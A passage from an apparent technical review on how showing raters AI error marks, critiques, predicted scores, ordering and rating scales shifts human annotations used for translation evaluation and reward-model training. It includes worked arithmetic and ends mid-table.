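The last row is the paper's main result. The time per mark fell mostly because raters made more marks. They spent only 10% less time on each segment, so they weren't working twice as fast. (Dividing 58 seconds by 0.45 marks gives about 129 seconds, so the 71 must come from some other calculation.) GPT-4 alone made 1.51 marks per segment, and the assisted raters ended up close to that number.

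Raters who saw the marks also gave lower scores, perhaps because the marks drew attention to errors in each translation. Their scores were probably a little more accurate, with a correlation of 0.29 with an earlier, more detailed expert evaluation, compared with 0.24 for unaided scores. GPT-4's own marks reached 0.42. But GPT-4 had also produced one of the competing sets of translations, and that set came first both by GPT-4's marks and by the assisted raters' scores. Zouhar and colleagues warn that the method favours systems built on the model that supplies the marks.

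### Whether raters accept wrong marks

Zouhar and colleagues concluded that raters rarely accepted GPT-4's error marks uncritically, based partly on the finding that raters made as many edits at the end of the job as at the beginning. That rules out growing complacency, but not heavy reliance from the start. When GPT-4 marked nothing in a segment, raters added nothing 88% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-4 misses few errors, but raters who simply trusted the unmarked segments would produce the same figure.

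The study's most direct test used deliberately corrupted translations. In one, a sentence about a postponed meeting ended in "squirrels are never". Assisted raters saw GPT-4's error marks elsewhere in the text, but none on the corrupted words. They still marked those words as errors 71% of the time, compared with 56% for unaided raters, so GPT-4's marks did not keep them from noticing a glaring error. But they were less likely to score the corrupted version below the original, doing so in 76% of cases, compared with 86% for unaided raters.

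All of these planted errors were unmarked, and the researchers never planted a mark on correct words, so the test can't show how often raters accept an invented error. The test may also have made raters more suspicious than usual. They accepted 84% of GPT-4's marks in the document just before a corrupted one and 73% in the document just after. The 12 checks in every 100 segments gave them regular reminders to be careful, which most labelling projects don't provide.

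Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) ran the missing test at Google in *MQM Re-Annotation*. Professional translators revised error marks on news translations without knowing whether the marks were their own, another rater's or an AI system's. The table shows what they did with the marks, as a percentage of the original number, first for Chinese–English and then for English–German.

| Source of the original marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Added |
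|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rater | 81, 83 | 8, 6 | 11, 10 | 30, 41 |
| Another rater | 62, 67 | 13, 12 | 25, 21 | 59, 55 |
| AI system | 48, 48 | 23, 28 | 29, 25 | 174, 202 |

Raters changed or deleted about half of the AI's marks without knowing that an AI had made them, so they must have judged the marks on their merits. They also added at least 30% more marks when revising their own earlier work. Part of the benefit of revising marks therefore comes from reading the translation a second time, whoever made the marks.

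Raters added many marks to the AI's mostly because it had made so few. People working from scratch marked 2.7 times as many errors as the AI. Raters who started from the AI's marks finished with roughly 2.5 to 2.8 times its total, about as many as they would have made from scratch. Those who started from another person's marks finished with about a third more than that person. These figures are approximate because the percentages are averages across raters, but they suggest that people stop at a lower total when they start from a text with few marks. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, the AI marked more errors than people did, and the total went up.

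To test for over-reliance, the researchers took one document in each language pair and put "major error" marks on random words that none of three earlier raters had marked. They expected raters to keep almost none of these marks, but raters kept 12.8% in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. A few raters account for much of this, including one who kept 78.8%. The median rater kept 8.8% and 13.5%, respectively. Raters probably accept more of the marks an AI makes by mistake, because those are more likely to fall on wording that looks slightly odd, while marks on random words should be easy to dismiss.

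Even so, Riley and colleagues found that the AI's marks improved the ratings on the whole. Raters who started from them agreed more closely with a reference set that people had marked and then revised. No AI marks went into that set, so copied AI errors can't explain the closer agreement. Raters saved little time, 12% for Chinese–English and 2% for English–German.

### Highlights for professional editors

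A highlight can also draw attention away from the rest of the text, and the best evidence comes from editing. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional editors corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no highlights, some saw likely errors highlighted by one of two automatic methods, and some saw highlights on words that at least two of three earlier editors had changed.

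Italian editors changed 5% of the text without highlights and 12–16% with them. Dutch editors changed less with highlights, 9–11% compared with 14% without. Sarti and colleagues suggest a cultural explanation, but each group had three editors per language, so the results may just reflect differences between individuals.

To find out whether highlights identified real problems or just prompted people to edit, the researchers checked how editors without highlights had treated the same words. The table covers the highlights based on earlier editors' changes. The figures for unhighlighted words are derived from ratios in the paper.

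| Share of text edited | Italian, highlights hidden | Italian, highlights shown | Dutch, highlights hidden | Dutch, highlights shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | 18% | 37% | 28% | 26% |
| Other words | 3% | 8% | 11% | 6% |

The Italian editors who saw highlights changed more of both the highlighted words and the remaining text. The Dutch editors changed about as many of the highlighted words as they would have without highlights, but only about half as much of the remaining text. The highlights may have led them to skim the rest. Independent reviewers counted the errors left in a sample of the edited translations. With these highlights, the count fell from 98 to 44 in Italian but rose from 101 to 120 in Dutch.

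Highlights did help editors correct serious errors. The researchers had planted 13 of these, for instance by reversing a statement's meaning, and editors with highlights corrected 16–20% more of them. But most editors said the highlights had not influenced their work, which suggests that raters' own reports are a poor measure of whether a display affected them.

van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter edits?*, had eight English–Dutch translators work both with and without highlights. They fixed 62.5% of planted serious errors unaided, 90.6% with highlights, and 84.4% when the highlights came with suggested corrections. But the researchers had added highlights by hand wherever the AI missed a planted error. One of the AI systems had found only 11 of the 16. If translators fixed the other five at the unaided rate, the total would be about 82%, and it would be lower still if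 the highlights made them read the rest less carefully. Neither highlights nor suggestions made the translators faster or raised the overall quality of their work.

### Edited drafts and the examples made from them

Someone who edits a draft usually leaves most of it alone. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), edited texts overlapped with their machine drafts by 0.78 on a scale where 1 means the same words. This may not reflect bias, since good text needs few changes, and drafts written by people overlapped with their edited versions by 0.92. *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) found that professionals edited only 37 of 150 German–English machine-translated segments, and even fewer of the human translations. How much editors change does depend on the draft. In *DivEMT* (2022), they changed more of one system's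 drafts than another's without knowing that there were two systems.

Comparisons with translations written from scratch are better evidence that drafts influence the result. *Post-editese* (2019) found that edited machine translations were simpler, more conventional and closer to the patterns of the source language than those written from scratch, though earlier research had found them equal or better in quality. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared drafts from three systems and found that translators tended to produce worse edited versions from worse drafts. Experts in language technology who edited the same drafts did not show this pattern.

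Developers can use an edited response in two ways, which differ in how they handle errors the editor missed. Suppose a model drafts this answer for the tenant: "You can sublet if your landlord agrees." The lease requires written consent and sixty days' notice. An editor adds the notice period but overlooks that consent must be in writing.

If the edited answer becomes a training example, the model learns to imitate all of it, including the omission. Developers can also pair the edited answer with the original draft and label the edited one as preferred. A reward model can then learn that the notice period matters, but nothing about written consent, because neither answer mentions it. The omission does more harm if the edited answer is preferred to a response from elsewhere that states the consent rule correctly but is worse in other ways. The reward model may then learn that leaving out the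 rule is harmless, or even good.

Labelling the edited version as preferred also assumes that every edit is an improvement. If the editor had written "thirty days", the pair would train the reward model to score an answer with a false statement higher. A second rater who compared the two versions without knowing which was the draft might catch the mistake. None of the translation studies trained a model on the edited text, so these effects are inferences from how the training works.

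In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), people write a critique of a model's video caption instead of editing it directly, and the model rewrites the caption to match. The critique therefore has to identify every error and explain how to fix it. If the person overlooks an error because the draft reads smoothly, the model has no instruction to remove it.

### Critiques and invented flaws

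The best-known experiments on model-written critiques come from OpenAI and used models that are now several generations old. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked raters to list every fault they could find in a summary of a passage. Some raters saw up to eight critiques from a model and could adopt any of them with a click. They listed about 50% more faults than raters who saw none. When someone had deliberately written a hidden flaw into the summary, raters found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without them.

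Assisted raters also made more invalid criticisms, because they made more criticisms overall and a similar share were valid. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of assisted raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unaided raters. Valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. The assistance therefore added about one invalid criticism for every two valid ones. Raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted.

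The average rating of summaries written by the model also fell, from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Presumably only some of that drop was deserved. In an earlier trial, raters found 0.74 faults per summary unaided, 1.06 when they saw four critiques and 1.31 when they saw eight. A developer could probably make raters harsher just by showing them more critiques.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to computer code. They trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs, then had experienced programmers review code, either alone or starting from CriticGPT's comments. Starting from the comments made the programmers' reviews more thorough, but also led them to include more invented bugs and trivial complaints than programmers working alone. CriticGPT by itself produced even more of these errors and complaints. Programmers often deleted its comments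 or kept them unchanged, but less often added their own.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the response with the critique visible. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed that the response had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, second raters judged "flawless" responses that poorly only 6% of the time.

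The gap between 24% and 6% doesn't measure how much reading a critique changes a rating. The 24% covers only responses in which the critic had reported a problem, and these were probably already worse. Some second raters may also have accepted a reported problem that wasn't there. Having other raters judge the same responses without the critique would separate the critic's skill at picking out worse responses from its influence on the rater. Gold labels would then show whether that influence made the ratings more accurate.

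McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may introduce new, consistent biases into the ratings, but they didn't test the effect on a trained model because of the cost. CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models they compared it with started from the same underlying model, and Saunders and colleagues used one model for both summaries and critiques. A critic may overlook the kinds of mistake that its own model makes, which is also a risk when GPT-4 marks errors in its own translations.

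A critic can also change which faults raters count by looking for different ones than people do. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) had ChatGPT review 179 proposed code changes that people had already reviewed. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the issues the human reviewers had raised. It also reported many that they hadn't, about 40% of which were meaningful. A rater who starts from such a critique would learn of some real problems, but would have to find most of the ones people care about without its help.

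Reading the same critique may also make raters' scores more similar. In a trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people gave a paper scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6 based on one AI-written critique. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With one paper and eight people, the difference could easily be due to chance, but such agreement would look like reliability in a dataset.

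Part of deciding how to display a critique is deciding when to show it. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the company WirelessCar Sweden mostly preferred an AI review that appeared at the start over one they could ask for, though this depended on how well they knew the code. Their preference doesn't show that they reviewed code better that way, and a critique that appears first is more likely to influence what the reviewer reads.

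Later research has found mixed effects on accuracy. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people critiqued an AI's answers and, at a second stage, the AI's critiques of answers. On a set of maths questions, they were right 53.1% of the time at the first stage, compared with 46.1% for the AI's answers, and 56.3% at the second, compared with 47.7% for the AI's critiques. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested two other kinds of AI help, opposing arguments and guidance for research, and found no overall advantage over simply consulting a model. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides solutions in which experts annotated the errors, so researchers can check whether a critique led someone to a real error.

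Preference raters usually compare two responses instead of listing faults in one, and Saunders and colleagues first tried a comparison task. They measured accuracy against the combined judgment of five unaided people. Human-written critiques made a single rater measurably more accurate, but the gains from model-written critiques were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers dropped the comparison task because it needed far more labelling to show an effect.

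## Surrounding responses, order and rating scales

Raters almost always see other responses before or while judging one, even when they see no labels, scores or critiques. Another response may appear on the screen beside the one being rated, and the rater may have already seen dozens. These are usually model outputs too, so a developer who changes which models supply them can change a response's rating even if the response itself stays the same.

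### What came earlier in the queue

In *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, Toker, Sarne and Schler asked crowdworkers to score product reviews from 1 to 5 for how positive they were. People who started with very positive reviews gave lower scores overall, and people who started with very negative ones gave higher scores. This is a contrast effect, which Schwarz and Bless's account predicts when people judge items separately.

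The researchers measured error as the distance between a person's score and the average score from a large group who had seen the reviews in random order. Errors on the first five reviews were 19% larger than on the last five, presumably because people need to see some of the range of reviews before their scores settle.

To speed this up, Toker and colleagues had people rate three extra reviews first and discarded those scores. They chose the three using rules learned from earlier data. The first review should not be extreme. The second should be very negative and the third middling, and earlier raters should have largely agreed about both. The average error on the next 15 reviews was 0.47 points, compared with 0.54 after three random reviews and 0.58 with no warm-up. The same rules reduced the error for hotel reviews from 0.21 to 0.16.

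These figures leave out about 0.2 points of error that nobody could avoid, since a whole-number score can't match an average such as 3.4. With that error included, the total for the food reviews fell by about 14%, less than the 19% in the paper. Error was measured against the average opinion, so the warm-up moved people's ratings closer to the average, which makes them more accurate only if the average is right. A developer could still easily open each rating session with a few responses that cover the range of quality, though the benefit might wear off in sessions much longer than 15 items.

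Ratings can also drift over a session. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) summarises Beck's 2024 experiment with Eckman, Ma, Chew and Kreuter, in which people judged whether statements were hateful or offensive. The more statements people had already labelled, the less likely they were to call the next one hateful or offensive. The effect was statistically reliable but small. People may have become used to the language or been saving effort. In an earlier experiment in the same project, labels also changed when the questions about hate and offence appeared on two successive screens instead of one.

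Drift can appear between batches of work even when it doesn't appear within them. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled sentences from research papers, including whether the phrasing was annoying. Within each batch, neither changed how often they chose "annoying" after the first fifth of the work. But one of them chose it for 5.6% of recent sentences in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. Because the sentences came in random order, drift like this affects all groups of sentences about equally. It would therefore distort the overall rate of "annoying" responses, but not a comparison between two models' responses.

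Random order removes context when the items belong together. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) compared emotion ratings of speech clips that people heard either in random order or in their original context. The ratings differed, and people agreed more when the order was random. Higher agreement doesn't mean the random-order ratings are better, since a flat "fine" may mean something different after an argument. A rater judging the tenth turn of a chatbot conversation needs the first nine, even if they influence the rating.

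### The same voice among better voices

The clearest measurements of how surrounding outputs affect scores come from research on synthetic speech. Listeners rate short clips from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"), and researchers average the ratings. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started with ratings of 187 voices, a few of which were natural human speech. They then ran four more tests with new listeners, each time keeping roughly the best half of the voices and reusing clips from the original test.

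| Voices in the test | Largest fall in a voice's score | Rank correlation with the original test, top 11 voices | Clear differences among the top 11 (of 55 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | – | – | 2 |
| 93 | 1.05 | 0.83 | 11 |
| 46 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 17 |
| 23 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 25 |
| 11 | 1.28 | 0.31 | 25 |

One voice's score fell by 1.28 points, almost a third of the distance from 1 to 5, when listeners rated only the best 11 voices. Nobody had given any of those 11 a score of 1 in the original test, but many listeners did when they heard only those voices. Psychologists call this range-equalising bias, a tendency to spread scores over the whole scale whatever the quality of the items. Listeners still took some account of absolute quality, because they chose high scores more often than low ones. The best voices' scores barely changed, and the largest gain was 0.15 points.

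The narrower tests also revealed more differences among the top voices. With 187 voices, only two pairs among the top 11 differed by more than chance would explain. With 93 voices, 11 pairs did, even though each voice received fewer than half as many ratings. A wide range of quality pushes the ratings of good voices together at the top of the scale, which hides real differences between them.

Cooper and Yamagishi point out that the published scores of Tacotron 2, a well-known system, fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Being rated alongside better systems would produce this pattern, but the tests differed in too many ways to attribute the drop to that alone. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) therefore advises researchers not to compare scores across separate listening tests. The same caution should apply to chatbot scores. If a developer collects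 scores over two years while its models improve, a 4 from the first year and a 4 from the second may have been given to responses of quite different quality, and a reward model trained on both would treat them as equal.

Audio researchers have tried several remedies. One is to include a perfect recording and some deliberately degraded ones in every test to fix the ends of the scale. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment in which scores still shifted when the other samples changed, even though these recordings stayed the same. *MUSHRA-1S* (2025) keeps the fixed recordings but presents only one system at a time, which could limit the bias from rival systems. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024) has listeners score detailed attributes instead of giving one overall impression. Scores rose and the ranking of systems stayed much the same, which the paper attributes partly to listeners stretching their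 scores less across the scale.

### Left, right and a third option

Raters comparing two responses side by side may favour one position regardless of content. This bias seems to be small in humans. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, raters preferred the second response over the first by 5.1 percentage points. Some of that gap may reflect quality, because stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

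Swapping the positions of the responses is a better test, since their quality stays the same. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large evaluation of models in several languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the responses reversed. People's verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average, so position can have decided at most about one verdict in ten. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people who ranked four responses slightly favoured those further to the right. Language models that simulated the same users strongly favoured the first response, so a developer can't use simulated raters to estimate how position affects people.

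Randomising the sides easily neutralises a 5-point lean, because each response then benefits half the time. Without randomisation, the lean adds about 0.1 to the fitted reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. This effect is small, but it would be consistent if one model's responses always appeared on the right.

Some screens show three or more responses, which could cause a decoy effect. As *Instructed to Bias* (2023) explains, the standard test starts with two options that are hard to rank, then adds a third that is worse in every respect than one of them but not than the other. This decoy can draw people toward the option that clearly beats it, even though nobody should choose the decoy itself. The economist Dan Ariely tested this by offering MIT students magazine subscriptions. When they chose between a cheap online subscription and an expensive one that included print, 68 out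 of 100 took the cheap one. He then added a decoy, print alone at the same price as print plus online. According to *Is it Possible to Disregard Obsolete Requirements?* (2019), 84 then chose the expensive combination, 16 chose the cheap subscription, and none chose the decoy.

The decoy effect doesn't always appear. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) found none when people chose between lotteries, although only about 1.5% of them picked the inferior lottery. The suggested explanation is that each lottery had three possible prizes, which made it hard to notice that one lottery was worse than another in every respect. Chatbot responses are much harder to compare than lotteries, so the effect may be weak when people rate them. It might be stronger when a third response is obviously a worse version of one of the others, for instance when two come from the same model and one breaks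 off halfway. The Bradley-Terry formula can't represent this effect, because it assumes that the choice between two responses doesn't depend on a third.

### How the scale changes the answer

People also take information from the answer options. In 1985 Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. One group's options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other's ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". In the first group, 16.2% reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% in the second. The usual explanation is that people assume the middle of the scale describes a typical person and place themselves in relation to it.

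Raters can draw the same inference from a rating scale for AI responses, especially when its points have no labels. If a 4 is defined as "correct, with one minor omission", a rater who sees a predicted score of 4 can check whether that description fits the response. Without a definition, the rater may also infer from the predicted score what a 4 means, and so has less to check the score against.

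Labels don't remove the problem, because people interpret them differently. In *ODAQ* (2024), two laboratories collected quality ratings for the same processed recordings, and one group's scores were generally higher. The suggested reason is that listeners understood labels such as "poor" and "excellent" differently in different languages. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025) found that a single word in the listeners' training could affect their scores. One group had heard the term "anchor", which audio engineers use for a deliberately degraded recording in a test. These listeners gave a muffled recording a much lower score when it served as an anchor than when it appeared among other muffled recordings.

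The number of points on a rating scale affects how a shift in raters' opinions shows up in the data. Suppose a displayed score moves every rater's opinion by a fifth of a point. If they must answer in whole points, about four out of five will give the same answer as before, and one will move by a full point. On a scale from 0 to 100, nearly everyone will move a little. The average shift is about the same, but the share of raters who changed their answer differs greatly, so that share can't be compared across scales. The ends of the scale also limit shifts, since a rater who would already give a response 7 out of 7 can't go higher after seeing a generous prediction but can go lower after a harsh one.

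When raters choose between two responses, seeing a model's output changes a rater's choice only if the rater was nearly indifferent. The six-step scale in HelpSteer3-Preference has no midpoint, so a rater who finds two valid responses equally good must still favor one, and a model's verdict is an easy way to decide which. A tie option lets that rater record that they are equal.

But a tie option can make the bias worse if the developer then discards the ties, as some training methods require. Imagine 100 raters, of whom 30 prefer A, 30 prefer B and 40 have no preference. A note favouring A persuades ten of the undecided. With a tie option, the other 30 choose a tie, the developer discards their ratings, and A wins 40 of the remaining 70, or 57%. If they had to choose, those 30 would split evenly and A would win 55%. The developer could avoid this by keeping the ties as evidence that the responses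 are close.

A slider adds a starting position. If the handle on a 0–100 slider starts at 50, leaving it there takes no effort, and researchers can't tell whether the rater meant 50 or skipped the question. If the handle starts at the model's score, that score becomes a suggested label that the rater can accept by doing nothing. Röseler and colleagues found that anchoring was less consistent on visual scales than for typed numbers, but a pre-set handle may still bias ratings because part of its effect comes from saving the rater effort. Hiding the handle until the rater clicks avoids both problems.

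### Scores against comparisons

If scoring and direct comparison measured the same preference, the response with the higher score should also win the comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this with responses from Alpaca-7B, an early and now very weak model. People scored responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and compared the same responses in pairs. The table gives the percentage of 500 pairs with each combination of scoring and comparison results.

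| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| First scored higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Second scored higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The paper's headline result is that the two formats disagreed on about 60% of pairs (they agreed on 40.6%). Most of these disagreements involved ties. In 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while in 14.2% the formats gave opposite winners. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

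Ordinary disagreement between people may explain much of the rest. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. The same rule gives 63.1% for the table, so scores matched comparisons about as well as one person's comparisons matched other people's.

Better evidence that the format matters comes from how people judged two improved versions of the model, one selected using scores and the other using comparisons. Against a reference model, the comparison-based version won 45.1% of direct comparisons and the score-based version 39.2%. When people scored the responses instead, the two versions did nearly equally well. In one case the researchers examined closely, people who compared two responses chose the denser one because the other seemed dull beside it, while people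 who scored them marked the dense one down for not following the instructions.

Later datasets suggest that ratings and comparisons usually agree, but that comparisons pick up finer differences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters' preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness scores. When two responses had the same score on the 5-point scale, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

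A consistent preference could reflect quality or some surface feature that everyone notices. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether quality is tracked better by comparing two outputs or by scoring each one with a rubric, a detailed list of criteria written by legal experts. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to produce excellent, good and intermediate work on 30 realistic legal tasks, so that the outputs would differ in quality. Fifty-one lawyers then judged the outputs, alternating between the two methods from task to task.

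| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality output came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with intended quality, judgments pooled by task | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

(In the first row, tied rubric scores count as half.) The pooled result looks much stronger than the individual one because averaging many judgments cancels out noise, so even a modest lean decides the ranking. The rubrics did badly partly because the two outputs earned the same number of points on about three-quarters of the individual criteria.

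The better outputs were also usually longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker outputs to reverse which was longer, then collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the original preference above chance was associated with length. If that holds for the whole dataset, about 6 of the 17 points above chance remain after accounting for length, compared with 4 for the rubrics, whose scores may also depend partly on length. This isn't necessarily bias, since longer work may be better when a client needs every exception covered. But a difference in length is easy to notice when two documents are side by side, and judging by length would also save time.

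Neither format is clearly safer for training data. A comparison avoids scores that change meaning from year to year, because raters judge both responses together, but it encourages them to decide by the most visible difference. A rubric directs attention to criteria that someone can check afterwards, but it misses whatever its author left out.

### Ratings that change on their own

Some ratings change even when what the rater sees stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for people who had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. One person gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100, they examined three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. Scores within a pair differed by more than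 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

The researchers think many of these answers come from people who have no opinion or who form one on the spot from whatever seems relevant. Their own survey of wording effects adds little support because it had only 15 participants, and the roughly 13% who gave inconsistent answers were two people.

Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about half that gap, although the paper's introduction describes the full 13.2 points as the shift caused by filtering.

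The link between consistency and severity may also be partly an artefact. Someone who rates almost everything 100 can't be very inconsistent, so strict raters will look more reliable than people who use the whole scale. The 18.6% shows that the choice of raters matters a great deal, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

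Unstable ratings should be easier for a displayed output to move, even if raters behave sensibly. Suppose a rater's own score and a model's score both contain independent random errors, with typical sizes $s_r$ and $s_m$. The most accurate way to combine them gives the model's score the weight

$$w = \frac{s_r^2}{s_r^2 + s_m^2}$$

If the rater's typical error is 1 point and the model's is 2, the weight is 0.2, so the rater should move a fifth of the way toward the displayed score. If the rater's typical error is also 2, the weight is 0.5. Someone who forms an opinion on the spot may move further, because the display supplies some of the considerations that go into it. But unstable ratings don't always shift much. A rater who clicks at random without looking at the screen gives very unstable ratings, and the display has no effect on them.

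The evidence for this prediction is indirect. In the experiments with vaccine conversations and emission figures, suggestions seemed to matter most where raters were unsure, but neither experiment measured beforehand how stable each person's unaided answers were. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't vary what raters saw. A direct test would have people rate the same responses twice without help, some weeks apart, then show new raters randomly chosen scores for those responses. If the prediction is right, the displayed scores should change ratings most for the responses whose first two ratings differed most. Sorting by response would also be more practical than sorting by rater, since Röseler and colleagues could not reliably identify which people are easily anchored.

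## What shifted ratings do to the trained model

Unstable ratings do little harm to a trained model if their errors are independent of one another. Suppose raters' scores for a response vary by about 1 point around 5. The average of 100 scores will typically be off by 0.1, and the average of 10,000 by 0.01. But if something shown to the raters raises every score by half a point, both averages will be near 5.5, and the larger sample will make the developer more confident in the wrong number.

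When raters choose between two responses, random errors shrink the measured preference but leave the order intact. If 73% of raters prefer A and one click in ten goes to the wrong response, 68% of the recorded choices favour A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the fitted scores shrinks from 1.0 to about 0.8. Random errors would have to affect more than half of all clicks to put B ahead, whereas a shift that raters share can reverse a close preference by changing a few raters' choices.

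*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works out the arithmetic for raters under stress, without data. The same algebra applies to displays. If a display changes the probability of choosing A by $\delta$, and a fraction $f$ of ratings come from people who see it, the recorded preference moves by $f\delta$ however many ratings the developer collects. For example, a shift of 15 percentage points in a fifth of the ratings moves the recorded preference by 3 points. Raters who work under the same conditions may also give similar ratings. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the size of the shift, but it makes the shift harder to estimate.

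Comparing raters with one another won't reveal a bias they all share. *BA-DPO* (2026), a method that adjusts preference training for raters' biases, proves that the labels determine those biases only up to a common offset. For example, the labels may show that one rater's bias toward long answers is 0.5 greater than another's. But biases of 0.5 and 0 fit the labels as well as biases of 1.0 and 0.5, if the estimated quality of long answers changes to match.

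Random errors do harm in practice because training data are finite. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of a public dataset's 160,800 pairs, then trained two small reward models. With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy on untouched test labels fell by only 0.9 points. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive, halving when 16% of labels were swapped for one model and 33% for the other. The correlation between reward and response length also rose, from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30% of labels were swapped.

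### A score that pulls ratings toward it

Three simple models illustrate what a shared shift in ratings could do over repeated rounds of training. Their numbers are invented, and their results are not empirical findings.

In the first, each rating moves a fraction $w$ of the way from the unaided rating $q$ to the model's displayed prediction $m$:

$$r = (1-w)\,q + w\,m$$

The model's error is $m - q$. If raters relabel every item and the developer refits the model exactly to the new ratings, its next prediction equals $r$ and its error is $w$ times the old one. If $w = 0.4$, slightly more than the shifts of 0.17 to 0.35 that experimenters measured for television shows and jokes, a prediction that starts one star too high is 0.4 stars too high after one round, 0.16 after two and 0.06 after three. Ratings made without seeing the predictions would have removed the error in one round, so in this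 case showing the predictions only delays the correction.

Showing raters the prediction also makes its error look smaller than it is. The gap between the prediction and the assisted rating is $(1-w)$ times the true error, so the measured squared error is $(1-w)^2$, or 0.36, times the true squared error. A developer who measures the one-star error against ratings from people who saw the prediction will record a squared error of 0.36 instead of 1.

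The joke experiment suggests that the formula exaggerates the problem. With a shift of 0.35 stars per displayed star, the formula implies that showing people the predictions would cut the typical difference between ratings and predictions by 35%. The actual cut was only about 7%, perhaps because some of the difference is momentary variation that showing the prediction doesn't reduce.

The model is too optimistic in other ways. If the developer keeps the old ratings and adds an equally large batch each round, the error after three rounds is 0.22 stars instead of 0.06. If each refit introduces a new error, the total error no longer shrinks toward zero. Suppose the model can't quite learn what raters think of long answers, and overrates them by 0.3 stars each time it is trained. With unaided ratings, the error stays at 0.3. With the display, it grows to 0.42, then 0.47, and settles at 0.3/(1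 − 0.4), or 0.5. A test on assisted ratings would still show an error of 0.3.

### Errors that nobody corrects

In the second model, raters accept any prediction within a certain tolerance of their own view and replace the rest. For example, if the predicted scores for three responses are wrong by 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5 points, and raters tolerate errors of up to 1 point, they correct the third score in the first round and accept the other two. After retraining, raters accept every prediction, so the measured error is zero. The errors of 0.3 and 0.8 remain, and further rounds will not remove them.

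Joke ratings don't fit this model well. They moved 14% of the way toward a prediction that researchers had raised by half a star, and 35% of the way toward one raised by 1.5 stars. If people accepted small errors and rejected large ones, the percentage would have fallen as the error grew.

The second model better describes screens that ask people to accept or correct a suggestion. On these screens, the tolerance may depend less on an error's size than on how easy the error is to see. Raters in *Bias in the Loop* caught most misspelt figures but missed most errors in applying the rules for counting emissions. A model retrained on such labels would mostly stop misspelling figures but continue to misapply the rules. The rule errors are also easy to learn, since they follow whatever pattern led the original model to make them.

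### A hint beside one response

The third model concerns a choice between two responses. Let $d$ be the true reward gap between A and B, and suppose a hint such as "the model prefers A" adds $b$ to the log-odds that a rater chooses A. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and in the Bradley-Terry formula they equal the reward gap.) A hint for B subtracts $b$. With $d = -0.4$ and $b = 0.8$, the results are:

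| Hint | Raters who choose A | Gap the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | −0.4 |
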